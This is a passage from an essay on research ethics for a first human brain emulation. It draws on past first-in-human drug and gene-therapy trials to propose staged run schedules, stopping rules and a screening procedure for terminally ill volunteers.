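The example doesn't show that anyone can measure these values, and nobody has a unit for comparing hours of terror with years of good life. If −20 should have been −30, the first total would be −2 instead of +2, and no board could tell −20 from −30. The negative result is much less sensitive to such errors, since the harm of an unstoppable run would have to be 16 times smaller for the plan to break even. So I'd trust a sum like this to reject a plan, but not to approve one that comes out slightly positive.

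It also can't show that one party's gain makes up for another's loss. Suppose the team makes ten attempts and the results match the odds exactly, with one good life, four impaired emulations and five failures. The total is +20, but if each emulation is a separate being, four of them suffered and got nothing in return. Bradley and Saad argue that benefits don't carry over between lives, just as a thief doesn't repair a theft by giving a present to a stranger. Even within a single life, they doubt that pleasure cancels a wrong. They quote Schwitzgebel's remark that having backed a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose.

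There might be far more than ten attempts. Emma's creators adjust her settings by trial and error until she works, which takes the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, and they delete many versions along the way. A real team would probably have to do some of this tuning too. A board should therefore ask how many runs the team expects and weigh all of them, including any the team classes as debugging.

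### What evidence from animals a board could demand

Before any human attempt, animal emulation is the only possible source for the 40% figure in the example. The Declaration of Helsinki already requires adequate laboratory and, where appropriate, animal work. A board could require the team to test the same preservation, scanning and modelling steps it plans to use on the volunteer, first on mice and then on monkeys.

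Testing on animal emulations would require a lot of animals. If 30 emulations in a row showed no impairment, the true impairment rate could still be around 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the mechanism for halting an emulation fails less than once in 76 times would take about 230 successes without a failure. This is easier than it sounds, because the team can halt the same mouse emulation repeatedly. However, these trials would test only the mechanism. People who have worked towards a human emulation for twenty years might not use it promptly, so a board would also want stopping rules fixed in advance.

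The board could also demand proof that the team can recognise distress. The team could put known faults into some mouse emulations and test whether blinded observers can identify which ones are affected. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Painkillers could also test the team's measurements, because a measure of pain that doesn't fall when the simulated pain pathways are blocked probably isn't measuring pain. If emulated mice deserve the same care as real ones, however, the board should count deliberately damaging them as a harm.

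Good animal results would still leave much uncertain about how a human emulation would turn out. Experiments on mice can't show whether a human emulation will remember a spouse or understand where it is. Researchers also can't tune a human model against detailed recordings of the same living brain, as they can with a mouse. I expect the first human attempt to go worse than the last animal ones.

### The case for refusing every attempt

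In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, which would stop the project well before it reached a board. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be enormous and irreversible. He says the risk currently can't be calculated, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He considers it unethical to take a risk of this size without being able to calculate it. He would let the ban end early or continue past 2050, depending on further research.

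He also holds that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. If suffering counts double, that alone changes the result in the example from +2 to −6.

*Artificial Suffering* is mainly about scale. Metzinger fears an "explosion" of suffering across very large numbers of conscious machines, which one emulation on an isolated computer would not by itself cause. His argument applies to a first human attempt because success could lead to mass copying, but a ban on copying would deal with that more directly. His claim that the risk is incalculable is harder to answer. If he is right, researchers can't be confident that they have assessed the risks adequately, and the Declaration of Helsinki already bars them from proceeding without that confidence. A board could refuse on that ground today without a moratorium.

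The ban could also keep researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Since it covers research that knowingly risks artificial consciousness, it would presumably cover mouse emulations, which are the best way to learn how often emulation goes wrong. Metzinger acknowledges a version of this problem when he concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it. Schons's rough guess is that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, so a ban that ended on schedule might hardly delay it.

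*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the proposed moratorium is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. If the supposed error is attributing human-like suffering to an artefact, the objection is less convincing for a model copied from a human brain than for a chatbot.

Basl's *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness* stops short of a ban, proposing instead a presumption against creating conscious beings for research, which researchers can override in three ways. They can show that the risk of creating a being whose welfare matters is extremely low, but a human emulation project can hardly claim that, because it is trying to create such a being. They can show that the research is valuable enough to outweigh the harm, as they do with animals, but the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't allow that for human participants. Or they can take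 enough care to find out what is good for the being and treat it accordingly. This is easier with a human emulation than with other artificial minds, because its needs should be roughly those of a person and it may be able to say what they are.

Good treatment also depends on who is in control. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on condition that a man named Balthasar gets a device that can rewrite the child's personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably acts justly, but wrong if they are cruel and selfish, even though the child has no other chance of life. An emulation would be about as vulnerable as that child, and it couldn't agree to this in advance. If Chomanski is right, a board would need to know before approving a first attempt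 that someone outside the team could see what was happening to the emulation and order a halt, however good the team's character.

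## What earlier first-in-human trials teach about starting and stopping

The invented numbers for a first attempt were positive only if the team could end an impaired run within hours. Drug researchers have faced a similar difficulty for decades, because every first-in-human trial (the first test of an intervention on people after laboratory and animal work) exposes someone to effects that nobody can fully predict. Early trials in Philadelphia in 1999, London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016 killed or badly injured volunteers. A review board could adapt the rules that followed for use with emulations.

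### Six men in one hour

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human test of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. Six received the antibody and two a placebo. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives the timetable. Staff started the first infusion at 8:00 and another every ten minutes, and the sixth man to get the antibody received it at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing, so all six had received the antibody by the time the first could have felt ill.

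Their immune cells had released a flood of signalling proteins called cytokines. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing kidneys and damaged lungs. They survived, though one developed gangrene.

The men's starting dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram had looked cautious because it was 500 times smaller than the 50 mg per kilogram that had done monkeys no harm (Breckenridge, 2006, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, a talk on behalf of the British medicines regulator). A different method, which starts from the smallest dose expected to have any effect in humans, gave 0.005 mg per kilogram, 20 times less than the men received.

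Later research suggests that the lower figure would have been a good starting dose. In *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist*, Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues (2018) describe a second human trial of the same antibody at 1/1,000 to 1/14 of the 2006 dose, a range that includes 0.005 mg per kilogram. The volunteers had no adverse effects, and the researchers could still measure a response in their blood, so the developers would have lost very little information by starting low.

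The British regulator found no mistake in how the antibody was made, diluted or given, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. It did fault the company running the trial for lapses such as having no formal 24-hour medical cover. The trial's design was a worse failure. The protocol required a 14-day wait and a safety board's approval between groups of eight, but the men within each group were dosed only ten minutes apart. The application had named a cytokine reaction as a possible, though unlikely, risk. The ethics committee asked about the men's pay, but neither it nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the intervals.

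The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason to treat volunteers at the same time, apart from speed, cost, convenience and tidier blood measurements. It recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge. It also criticised the blood tests, because the team sent the cytokine samples to an outside laboratory and the doctors didn't have the results when they needed them.

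A government-appointed expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* lists one that addresses the ten-minute spacing: in similar trials, the team should dose one person first, then wait long enough for adverse reactions to develop before dosing anyone else.

### Harm on the fifth day

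Waiting a few hours would not have helped in the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like compounds. According to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016), 84 healthy volunteers had already taken the drug without severe adverse events, in single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. In January 2016 the team gave the next six men 50 mg a day. HealthDay (2016) reports that doctors later published four of these cases, and that three of the four men developed a rapidly worsening neurological illness, starting on the fifth day. One of the six died.

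No earlier volunteer had taken more than 200 mg in total (20 mg a day for ten days). The men in the 50 mg group passed that total with their fifth daily dose. Nobody has shown that the running total caused the harm. But a rule that capped the total at what earlier volunteers had tolerated, as well as capping the daily dose, would have required a review before the fifth dose. Daily dosing also left little time to think once one man was ill, because the others were due their next dose within a day.

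A French expert committee concluded in *Summary of conclusions* (2016), published by the medicines agency ANSM, that blocking FAAH could not by itself explain the illness and that the molecule was most likely involved. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators later agreed the harm was specific to this drug, because hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without anything similar. Nobody has fully explained the mechanism. The review *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes earlier warning signs in animals: deaths while researchers were raising the dose, and weakness and unsteady movement even at doses below the toxic level.

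France then introduced new rules on safety reporting in volunteer trials and on authorising trial sites. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its guideline on first-in-human trials. Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* says the draft revision took account of the lessons from Rennes.

### What nobody told Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and medication kept it under control. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that he had little to gain from the gene-therapy trial he joined at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, and that he volunteered because the knowledge might help others. On 13 September doctors injected him with about 38 trillion particles of a modified virus carrying a working gene. He had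 a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

*Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* reports that nobody had told Jesse Gelsinger about dangerous side effects in earlier patients, or about three monkeys that had died after injections. It also says that adverse effects went unreported to the FDA because of the researchers' ties to a biotechnology company. The principal investigator held shares in a company that stood to gain millions of dollars from the results. The family's lawsuit alleged that the university was also due a stake in the sponsor, but the case settled, so no court ruled on what the investigators should have disclosed.

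The death drew attention to conflicts of interest across American research. According to *Members of the Same Club*, by 2011 investigators generally had to disclose such conflicts to their universities and could hold no more than $10,000 in a company whose product they were testing.

For an emulation project, the equivalent of the dead monkeys is the record of earlier animal runs. The team should show the full record to the volunteer as well as the board. A $10,000 limit would be hard to apply to the whole team, because the founders of an emulation company will own much of it. The limit would be easier to apply to whoever decides whether a run continues.

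### Five safeguards, adapted

EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017, in effect since February 2018) is the best available template because it details how a team should start a trial and when it must stop. It covers only medicines, so it wouldn't bind anyone running an emulation.

**One participant first.** Under the guideline, only one person should receive the first active dose in each group, unless the sponsor can justify doing otherwise. An emulation team should likewise start one emulation and make no copies. Running six copies from one scan would be even harder to justify than dosing six men in one morning, because the copies would share every fault in the scan. The team would learn little more from six than from one, and all six might suffer.

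**A waiting period** must follow the first dose, so that the team can watch for reactions and review all the data before treating anyone else. The team may extend the planned review between groups, but may not shorten it without a formal amendment to the trial. While an emulation is paused, people can study its recordings, but nothing further happens to it. A fault that takes five subjective days to appear won't appear until the emulation has run that long. The first emulation therefore has to stay well ahead of any later copy in subjective time, however much calendar time has passed.

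In a first-in-human trial, the sponsor has to justify the starting dose, limit the size of each increase and set a maximum in advance. For an emulation, the starting point should be the shortest and slowest run that can answer the next question.

The guideline requires written conclusions from any review group before a trial moves on, but only recommends that the sponsor consider including independent experts. That is too weak for a participant who can't walk out. The London trial had a safety board, but the plan required its approval only between groups, and the harm happened within the first group. A monitoring committee for an emulation needs to see the recordings live and have its own means of pausing the run. None of its members should have a financial interest in the sponsor.

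A stopping rule is a condition, written before a study starts, that obliges the team to halt it. Under the guideline, these rules should be unambiguous, take effect immediately, and specify whether the halt is temporary or final. In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction is enough to halt a trial if it is "at least possibly related" to the drug. With the same wording, the team running Ms A's emulation wouldn't need to know the cause of its slurred speech before halting. The team should pause the emulation rather than delete it.

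### Measuring exposure

In a drug trial, exposure depends on how much of the drug is in the body and for how long. For emulations, a board could define it as follows:

exposure = clock time × speed × number of copies

Six copies of an emulation running for ten minutes at 100 times the speed of a biological brain accumulate 10 × 100 × 6 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of subjective time between them. More than four days of experience could therefore occur while a technician was out of the room for ten minutes.

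The total doesn't show how long each emulation has been running. Here each copy would live through 16 hours and 40 minutes, but one emulation running alone for 100 hours would give the same total. A board should cap both the total and the time each emulation runs. Similarly, under the guideline, reviewers should look at the highest drug exposure in any individual, not the group's average.

An early trial has no good reason to run an emulation faster than normal speed. At 100 times normal speed, if an observer takes 30 seconds to notice distress and halt the run, another 50 subjective minutes of distress will pass. At any speed above normal, the team would need software that pauses the run automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, and they would have to trust that measurement.

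Teams must count every restart toward an emulation's total exposure. Volunteers in drug trials may sometimes join a later group after a washout period, in which the first dose clears from the body. Restoring an emulation from yesterday's saved state leaves it with no memory of today, but any fear it felt today still happened, so a team shouldn't treat the restoration as a washout. Twenty one-hour attempts from the same saved state are 20 hours of exposure, even though the emulation remembers at most one of them.

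The formula doesn't measure intensity, so it counts an hour of boredom the same as an hour of panic. Researchers can use it to limit how long something may go wrong, but not to detect whether something has gone wrong.

### A staged schedule for Ms A's emulation

The following schedule is a draft, and its numbers are invented. It allows only one emulation, with no copies, running no faster than normal speed. Between stages, the emulation stays paused for at least seven days while the committee reviews the recordings, and the next stage can't begin until the committee approves it in writing.

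| Stage | Run | Subjective time | Question | The team must halt if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Animal emulations only | None for Ms A's emulation | Can the committee halt a run by itself? | any attempt to halt a run fails |
| 1 | 10 minutes at one-tenth speed | 1 minute | Is the brain activity stable? | activity resembles a seizure, or matches a pattern that went with distress in animals |
| 2 | 10 minutes at normal speed | 10 minutes | Can it perceive things and answer yes or no? | there are signs of pain or panic, or it has no reliable way to answer after 5 minutes |
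| 3 | 1 hour at normal speed | 1 hour | Can it speak and form new memories? | its speech is worse than in Ms A's last recording, or it twice forgets something within 10 minutes |
| 4 | Six separate hours at normal speed | 6 hours | Does it stay the same from session to session? | any test score falls clearly below its stage 3 level |
| 5 | 24 hours without a break | 24 hours | Can it sleep, and do slower faults appear? | it can't sleep, or it is more confused at the end than at the start |

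At every stage, the team also pauses the run immediately if the emulation asks to stop or shows a single sign of severe distress. This rule does not cover what the team owes the emulation after a request to stop.

The stages total 31 hours and 11 minutes, less than a third of the exposure in the ten-minute run with six copies. The increase from one stage to the next shrinks from tenfold to fourfold, because faults that build up slowly are most likely in the longer runs.

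In the original case, the team noticed the forgetting on day 3. If the fault was there from the beginning, this schedule would catch it in stage 3, less than 72 minutes into the emulation's existence. If it developed with running time, the team should see a falling score in stage 4. Either way, the team couldn't just reload the last saved state and try again. Once a dose meets a stopping rule for dose increases, the guideline forbids repeating it and allows only a lower one. Similarly, the team would have to find and correct the fault, then return to an earlier stage.

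The stage 3 rule on speech depends on recordings of Ms A from shortly before her death, because her disease may have made her hard to understand, and an emulation that speaks as badly as she did is accurate. EMA likewise advises looking at changes from a participant's own baseline as well as fixed limits.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Stopping is much easier with an emulation. Doctors in London couldn't remove the antibody from the six men, so they had to treat them with steroids and dialysis while it did its damage. A team can pause an emulation, so a false alarm causes little more than a delay and some wasted computing time. This is a good reason to set stopping thresholds much lower than in a drug trial, where halting can waste months of work and lose a useful treatment. But a pause only prevents further harm, and it can't help if nobody notices the emulation's distress.

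Animal results may be even less reliable for emulations than for drugs. TGN1412 appeared to bind to its target identically in monkeys and people, and the margin of safety was still illusory. With an emulation, the gap between mouse and human is obvious from the start. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, it took six years to work out why the earlier tests of TGN1412 had given no proper warning. Part of the reason, according to Langenhorst and colleagues, is that laboratory rodents grow up in such clean conditions that they have few of the memory T cells that released most of the cytokines in the men in the trial, and that human blood cells didn't react in the dish either. The monkey data could not have revealed this.

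Drug developers partly fill the gap by testing on human cells, which the Royal Statistical Society recommended for setting the first dose of drugs like TGN1412. An emulation team could model small pieces of human brain and compare their activity with recordings from living tissue. A model of one cubic millimetre is unlikely to be conscious, and it could reveal errors in the modelling of human synapses that mouse work would miss. It couldn't show whether an emulation of the whole brain would be confused.

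Harm to an emulation may also be invisible from outside. The men in London had headaches, vomiting and swollen faces, so it was obvious that something was wrong. All six men given the drug fell ill and neither of the two given a placebo did, which has a probability of about 3.6% on a standard test if the drug made no difference. That is modest statistical evidence, but as the Royal Statistical Society pointed out, commentators were rightly certain anyway, because people given a placebo almost never react like that. Observers of a first emulation won't have this background knowledge, because nobody has ever seen a healthy one. If the link to its simulated voice and face is broken, it might seem calm while it is terrified. The team will have a record of every simulated neuron, but no established way to read suffering from it. Stage 2 therefore stops if the emulation has no reliable way to answer.

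The greatest difficulty is finding a dose low enough to be harmless. A small enough amount of a drug does nothing, and the team can increase it from there. An emulation has no obvious equivalent, because running only part of the brain could be worse than running all of it. A model without working senses might be awake in darkness and silence, and one without the circuits for forming memories might be bewildered for as long as it ran. Leaving out the pain system, as Sandberg suggested for animal emulations, is more promising, provided that the team can identify the right circuits and doesn't disable the emulation's means of reporting other kinds of distress.

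The schedule begins with one subjective minute of the complete model because shortening the run is safer than running a reduced model of the brain. But if the emulation wakes in terror, the terror may last the whole minute, and that may be too short for anyone to explain to the emulation where it is.

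## Choosing the volunteer: terminally ill people and people already preserved

Before any staged schedule can start, the sponsor has to choose whose brain to scan. Most drug trials begin with healthy volunteers, but scanning destroys the brain, so it would kill a healthy volunteer. The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will cause death, "except, perhaps," when the doctors experiment on themselves. The first volunteer will therefore probably be someone who is already dying, or someone who died years ago and was preserved.

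### The 14-minute limit

Preservation limits the choice to people whose death a team can attend. Once the heart stops, clots can keep preserving fluid out of the brain. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review, explains that cells around the small blood vessels also swell and the vessel walls tighten and then break down, so the fluid spreads less and less evenly.

In March 2026 the American company Nectome released a preprint estimating that a team has about 14 minutes after death to start washing out the blood. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reproduces the abstract. The researchers worked on pigs, whose brains and blood vessels resemble ours. According to New Scientist's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026), they inserted a tube into the heart about ten minutes after it stopped, flushed out the blood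 and pumped in aldehydes to fix the tissue. They then added antifreeze compounds and cooled the brain to about −32°C. In early attempts the fluid began to flow around 18 minutes after death, and samples showed clear cell damage. When the team cut the delay to just under 14 minutes, neurons and synapses looked intact. Nectome allows itself only 12 minutes when it describes its service to customers.

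The preprint has not yet undergone peer review. It claims that every connection in the whole brain could be traced back to its neurons, but the samples New Scientist describes came from the brain's outermost layer. The time limit may also be shorter in people. *Characterizing the physiology of circulatory arrest in humans* (2025) followed 39 dying adults and found that blood flow and oxygen in the brain ceased before the general circulation did. Counting from when the heart stops would therefore underestimate how long the brain had gone without blood and oxygen.

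The closest real case to Ms A went badly. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), by Nectome's founder Aurelia Song, describes a 46-year-old man with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. Song began pumping preservative about 90 minutes after he died. She considers his the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. But the preservative never reached some regions, and the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who reviewed the images, didn't think the connections could be traced even in a region it had reached.

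Song had hoped for a window of two hours, which would have let her work with hospices and wait for patients to die naturally. She concluded that a 12-minute window requires a planned death. Assisted death lets the patient choose the day, but the exact time is still unpredictable. Patients in Oregon have to take the drugs themselves and usually die within an hour or so, but a few have lived for more than a day afterward. The surgeons have to wait nearby and can't touch the patient until someone has declared death.

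### Nectome's plan for Oregon

Nectome became widely known in 2018, when MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* quoted a founder who compared the experience to physician-assisted suicide. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reported that the university ended the contract that April.

Nectome returned with a public offer in March 2026. Song's *Less Dead* (2026) invites terminally ill people to plan ahead, spend a few days with their families at a centre in Oregon, and have an assisted death there. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, told New Scientist that these people would donate their brains and bodies for research, and that an independent doctor would prescribe the drugs. Song hoped to begin before the end of the year, once the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth started, had accredited the company.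 In May, Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) predicted the first invitations within months. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, an undated article that appeared after a physician survey published that month, says Nectome still does not provide the service.

A scientist at a rival organisation, Sparks Brain Preservation, argued that the offer was premature. Commenting on Harms's *Nectome: All That I Know* (2026), the scientist quoted the Foundation's 2018 conditions, under which a team should test the entire procedure on animals or donated human bodies and publish the results for doctors to review before offering it to patients. The scientist said that no organisation has done this. A rival has an interest in making that claim, but a review board could easily check it.

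Buying storage from Nectome doesn't make someone a volunteer for a first emulation. The company asks its clients which methods of revival they would accept. One of its sample answers would rule a client out, because it allows destructive uploading only after 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it.

Preservation customers would also be a poor pool of volunteers. Harms, who bought two preservations, reports an early price of $20,000 after a 92% discount, which implies a full price of about $250,000. People who pay that much tend to be rich and to already believe that the method works.

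### What American physicians think

The doctors who would assess and care for these patients are divided on whether future revival is plausible. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians (150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties) in October 2025 through a website that verifies medical registration. Of the respondents, 27.9% considered some form of future revival somewhat or very plausible, and 47.0% considered it somewhat or very implausible.

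The survey also asked about steps that could improve preservation:

| Proposal | Should be allowed | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Give a dying patient a blood thinner before death, to prevent clots | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| Start preserving after an assisted death, once someone has declared the patient dead | 68% | 11.4% |
| Start once the drugs have made the patient unconscious, while the heart still beats | 44.3% | 28.8% |

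The last proposal would need a change in the law. It would give the best tissue, but the surgery itself might kill the patient. The wording of the question may have increased support for it, because doctors were first told that waiting for the heart to stop can significantly reduce quality. Two of the survey's three authors also work for organisations involved in preservation.

Volunteers could easily misread another of the survey's figures. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that a brain would still hold enough of a patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. That estimate assumed preservation within minutes and tests showing intact structure down to the synapses. A volunteer would also need the scan, the model and the first run to work. If each had an even chance, which is generous for a first attempt, the overall chance would be 25.5% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or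 about 3%.

The paper compares its 25.5% figure with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation outside hospital. Researchers got the resuscitation figure by counting survivors, but nobody has ever survived preservation. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty differ.

### Two dying heart patients

Surgeons have often tried radical operations first on people with no other hope. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard gave Louis Washkansky, a Cape Town man with severe heart failure, the first human-to-human heart transplant. Washkansky died of pneumonia 18 days later, after drugs to prevent rejection had weakened his immune system. In January 2022, surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a heart from a gene-edited pig into David Bennett, who was 57 and ineligible for a human heart. The FDA had authorised the operation as an emergency measure. Bennett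 said beforehand, "It was either die or do this transplant." He lived for two months after the operation.

Both men wanted to live and would probably have died soon without surgery. Their cases are a reasonable precedent for recruiting dying people, and heart transplants now often give patients ten years or more. Washkansky's case is also a warning about what enthusiastic doctors tell dying people. Barnard told him and his wife that the operation had an 80% chance of success, and the ethicists Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse later called such claims unfounded.

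The comparison with heart transplant patients is weaker in two respects. Washkansky and Bennett woke up as the men who had agreed to surgery, whereas an emulation might be someone new. Both men also needed surgery soon. Bennett's heart would have failed long before pig transplants improved, but a volunteer whose brain is safely preserved can wait for emulation to improve.

### Whether a dying volunteer has little to lose

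The usual argument for accepting dying volunteers is that they risk less than anyone else, as long as the study doesn't bring their deaths forward. Ms A also has a strong motive, since emulation may be her only chance of surviving, and she may want her death to be useful. Respect for autonomy, the right to decide about one's own life, also supports letting her volunteer. If she is allowed to choose death, it would be strange to forbid her to decide what happens to her brain afterwards.

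The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo argues in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (2016) that preservation is a potentially life-saving medical procedure. If so, ordinary medical ethics would entitle patients to choose it unless the harm to society greatly outweighed the benefit. Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg made the related argument in 2017 that ending a terminal patient's life differs morally from euthanasia when it is done in the hope of extending that life later.

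These arguments justify preservation better than they justify a first emulation. Ms A must have her brain preserved within minutes or lose the chance for good, but nobody has to scan it that year. While it is in storage, she still has the chance of a later, better attempt. The first team would end that chance by using up her brain with a less reliable scanner and model than later teams would have.

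Waiting also has risks. In the 1970s nine bodies thawed in a Californian vault after the cryonics group storing them ran short of money. A volunteer might also prefer a poor chance of seeing a living husband again to a good chance of waking among strangers. These are sensible reasons for going first, but they are much more specific than having nothing to lose, and a board should find out whether the volunteer holds them.

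The most familiar objection to choosing terminally ill volunteers is that someone facing death may agree to almost anything, so critics doubt that their consent is free. But people whose illness leaves them few options can still be capable of choosing between them. Excluding desperate people can also put healthier people at risk, as it did in the gene-therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. The researchers first considered treating babies with the fatal form of his disorder, but the bioethicist Arthur Caplan advised against it because he thought their parents would be too desperate to consent freely. The team instead recruited adults with mild disease, including Gelsinger, who had decades ahead of him.

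Mistaken hope worries me more in practice than in principle. A good explanation could correct it, but the people giving the explanation may not want to. Research ethicists call it therapeutic misconception when a participant believes a study is designed to treat them rather than to produce knowledge. Song writes that Nectome has evidence that it preserves everything needed for revival, but the pig experiments tested structure, and nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved brain.

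The hardest objection to answer is that the study might lead someone to die sooner. Motor neurone disease can damage parts of the brain involved in thought and behaviour, so Ms A may lose some of what she hopes to keep with each month she waits. The disease also weakens the muscles she needs to take the drugs. She and the sponsor both want a good scan, so both have reason to prefer an early date. Oregon limits the lost time somewhat by requiring two doctors to expect the patient to die within six months, but such predictions are often wrong. Sandberg's comparison with assisted suicide at unknown odds best fits a volunteer who would otherwise have wanted those months.

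### People already in cryonic storage

Several hundred people worldwide are already preserved, including more than 250 at the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, according to Formosa Deportiva. Choosing one of them would avoid the worst problem with using dying volunteers, which is that someone might die earlier for the sake of the study.

People already preserved are tempting to a sponsor because of their legal position. Alcor, a large American cryonics organisation, receives its members as anatomical gifts. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court upheld such a gift and allowed Alcor to dig up a man whose brother and sister had buried him. Michigan, by contrast, has regulated the Cryonics Institute as a cemetery. Under either arrangement, the person in storage is not a living patient or a human subject. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* describes an Oregon brain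 bank that works with donated bodies under a review-board exemption.

A sponsor who scanned a stored brain would therefore skip the volunteer stage, where an American review board has its clearest authority. A donation "for research" might make the scan lawful, but it is a weak justification for running the resulting emulation, especially if the donor signed before anyone had seriously proposed the technology.

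Agreeing to be revived doesn't amount to consenting to be the first person emulated. People who joined a cryonics organisation generally hoped that doctors would revive them once the methods worked, and many expected to get their own bodies back. A first emulation would test a method that nobody knew to work, which is nearly the opposite of what they agreed to. Some preserved people were also too young to volunteer for research as adults. In 2016 the High Court in London let the mother of a 14-year-old girl with cancer arrange the cryopreservation that her daughter had asked for.

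Brain damage is another problem with choosing people already preserved, because cryonics teams usually respond after a death. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, also by Song, describes a bracelet with instructions for whoever finds the member to cool the body, inject a blood thinner, start chest compressions and call Alcor. Coroners can cause further delay, and *The Right to Immediate Preservation* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should address this. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died and was not preserved until three hours after his death. Samples of his brain showed severe shrinkage, though no obvious ice damage.

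His case isn't hopeless. According to a 2026 abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, most cells and synapses in such samples were intact, and diluting the antifreeze brought some neurons back to their normal shape. Better methods may one day recover far more from these brains than a first team could, which is a good reason to leave them alone unless the person left clear instructions to be among the first emulated.

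### The case for healthy volunteers

In a 2018 paper on whom to upload first, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy instead want healthy, psychologically screened volunteers with no tie to the team. They expect that an emulation could quickly become, or be modified into, something far more intelligent than any human, so the first person's character matters to everyone else.

Psychological screening is worth adopting even if that never happens. An emulation may face confinement, strange sensations and long periods with only researchers for company, and some people would cope with that much better than others. Requiring the volunteer to be independent of the team also makes sense, although it conflicts with the exception in the Nuremberg Code. A founder who goes first shows sincerity, but colleagues may find it hard to halt a founder's emulation or admit that it has gone wrong.

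Health is the difficult criterion in choosing a volunteer. A healthy brain would give a better scan, and a healthy volunteer can decide without the pressure of a fatal diagnosis. But as long as scanning destroys the brain, it would end a life that could have lasted decades, and no existing assisted-dying law covers healthy people.

A sponsor could get most of the benefit by enrolling people while they are healthy and scanning them only if they later become terminally ill. Volunteers would have years to reconsider, and the team could record their speech, memory and brain activity before any illness. However, the sponsor would need to enroll many people. Harms guesses that 2% of Nectome's potential customers die each year, half of them in a way compatible with an assisted death in Oregon. At that rate, 1,000 enrolled people would yield about ten candidates a year before any screening.

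### A screening procedure

A board could require the following steps for a dying volunteer, with the sponsor paying for all of them but choosing none of the assessors.

1. **Keep the decision to die separate.** A doctor outside the project approves the assisted death before the team approaches the patient. Canadian guidance on organ donation after assisted death puts the decisions in this order. Because Ms A may already have read about the project, the doctor also asks whether she would choose the same date without it. If she wouldn't, the board turns her down.

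2. **Examine the brain.** Recent scans and memory tests should rule out dementia, stroke and tumours in the brain. Ms A might pass, but someone with a cancer that hasn't reached the brain would be a better candidate. If that person's emulation slurred its words, the team would at least know that the illness wasn't to blame.

3. **Assess capacity and mood.** A psychiatrist sees the volunteer twice, at least 15 days apart, and once without family in the room. Depression that might respond to treatment postpones the decision.

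4. **Test what she expects.** She explains in her own words what will probably happen. "I'll wake up cured" is a failing answer. She should be able to say that the likeliest results are no emulation at all or an impaired one, and that the emulation might not be her.

5. **Ask why she wants to go first.** The assessor offers free long-term storage as an alternative. Someone who prefers it has made a reasonable choice and leaves the study.

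6. **Check for ties and money.** She can't be an employee, investor or close relative of anyone on the team. She pays no fee, and her family receives nothing beyond expenses.

7. **Make refusal free.** Until she takes the drugs, she can withdraw from the scan and keep the same medical care, the same right to an assisted death and the offer of storage. An assessor asks her again, alone, on the last morning. If she hesitates, the team calls off the procedure for that day.

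## What the volunteer can consent to, and for whom

Once Ms A passes the screening, the team will ask her to sign a consent form. Her signature could seem to cover three separate things: preserving and scanning her brain, using the scan, and anything the team does to the running emulation.

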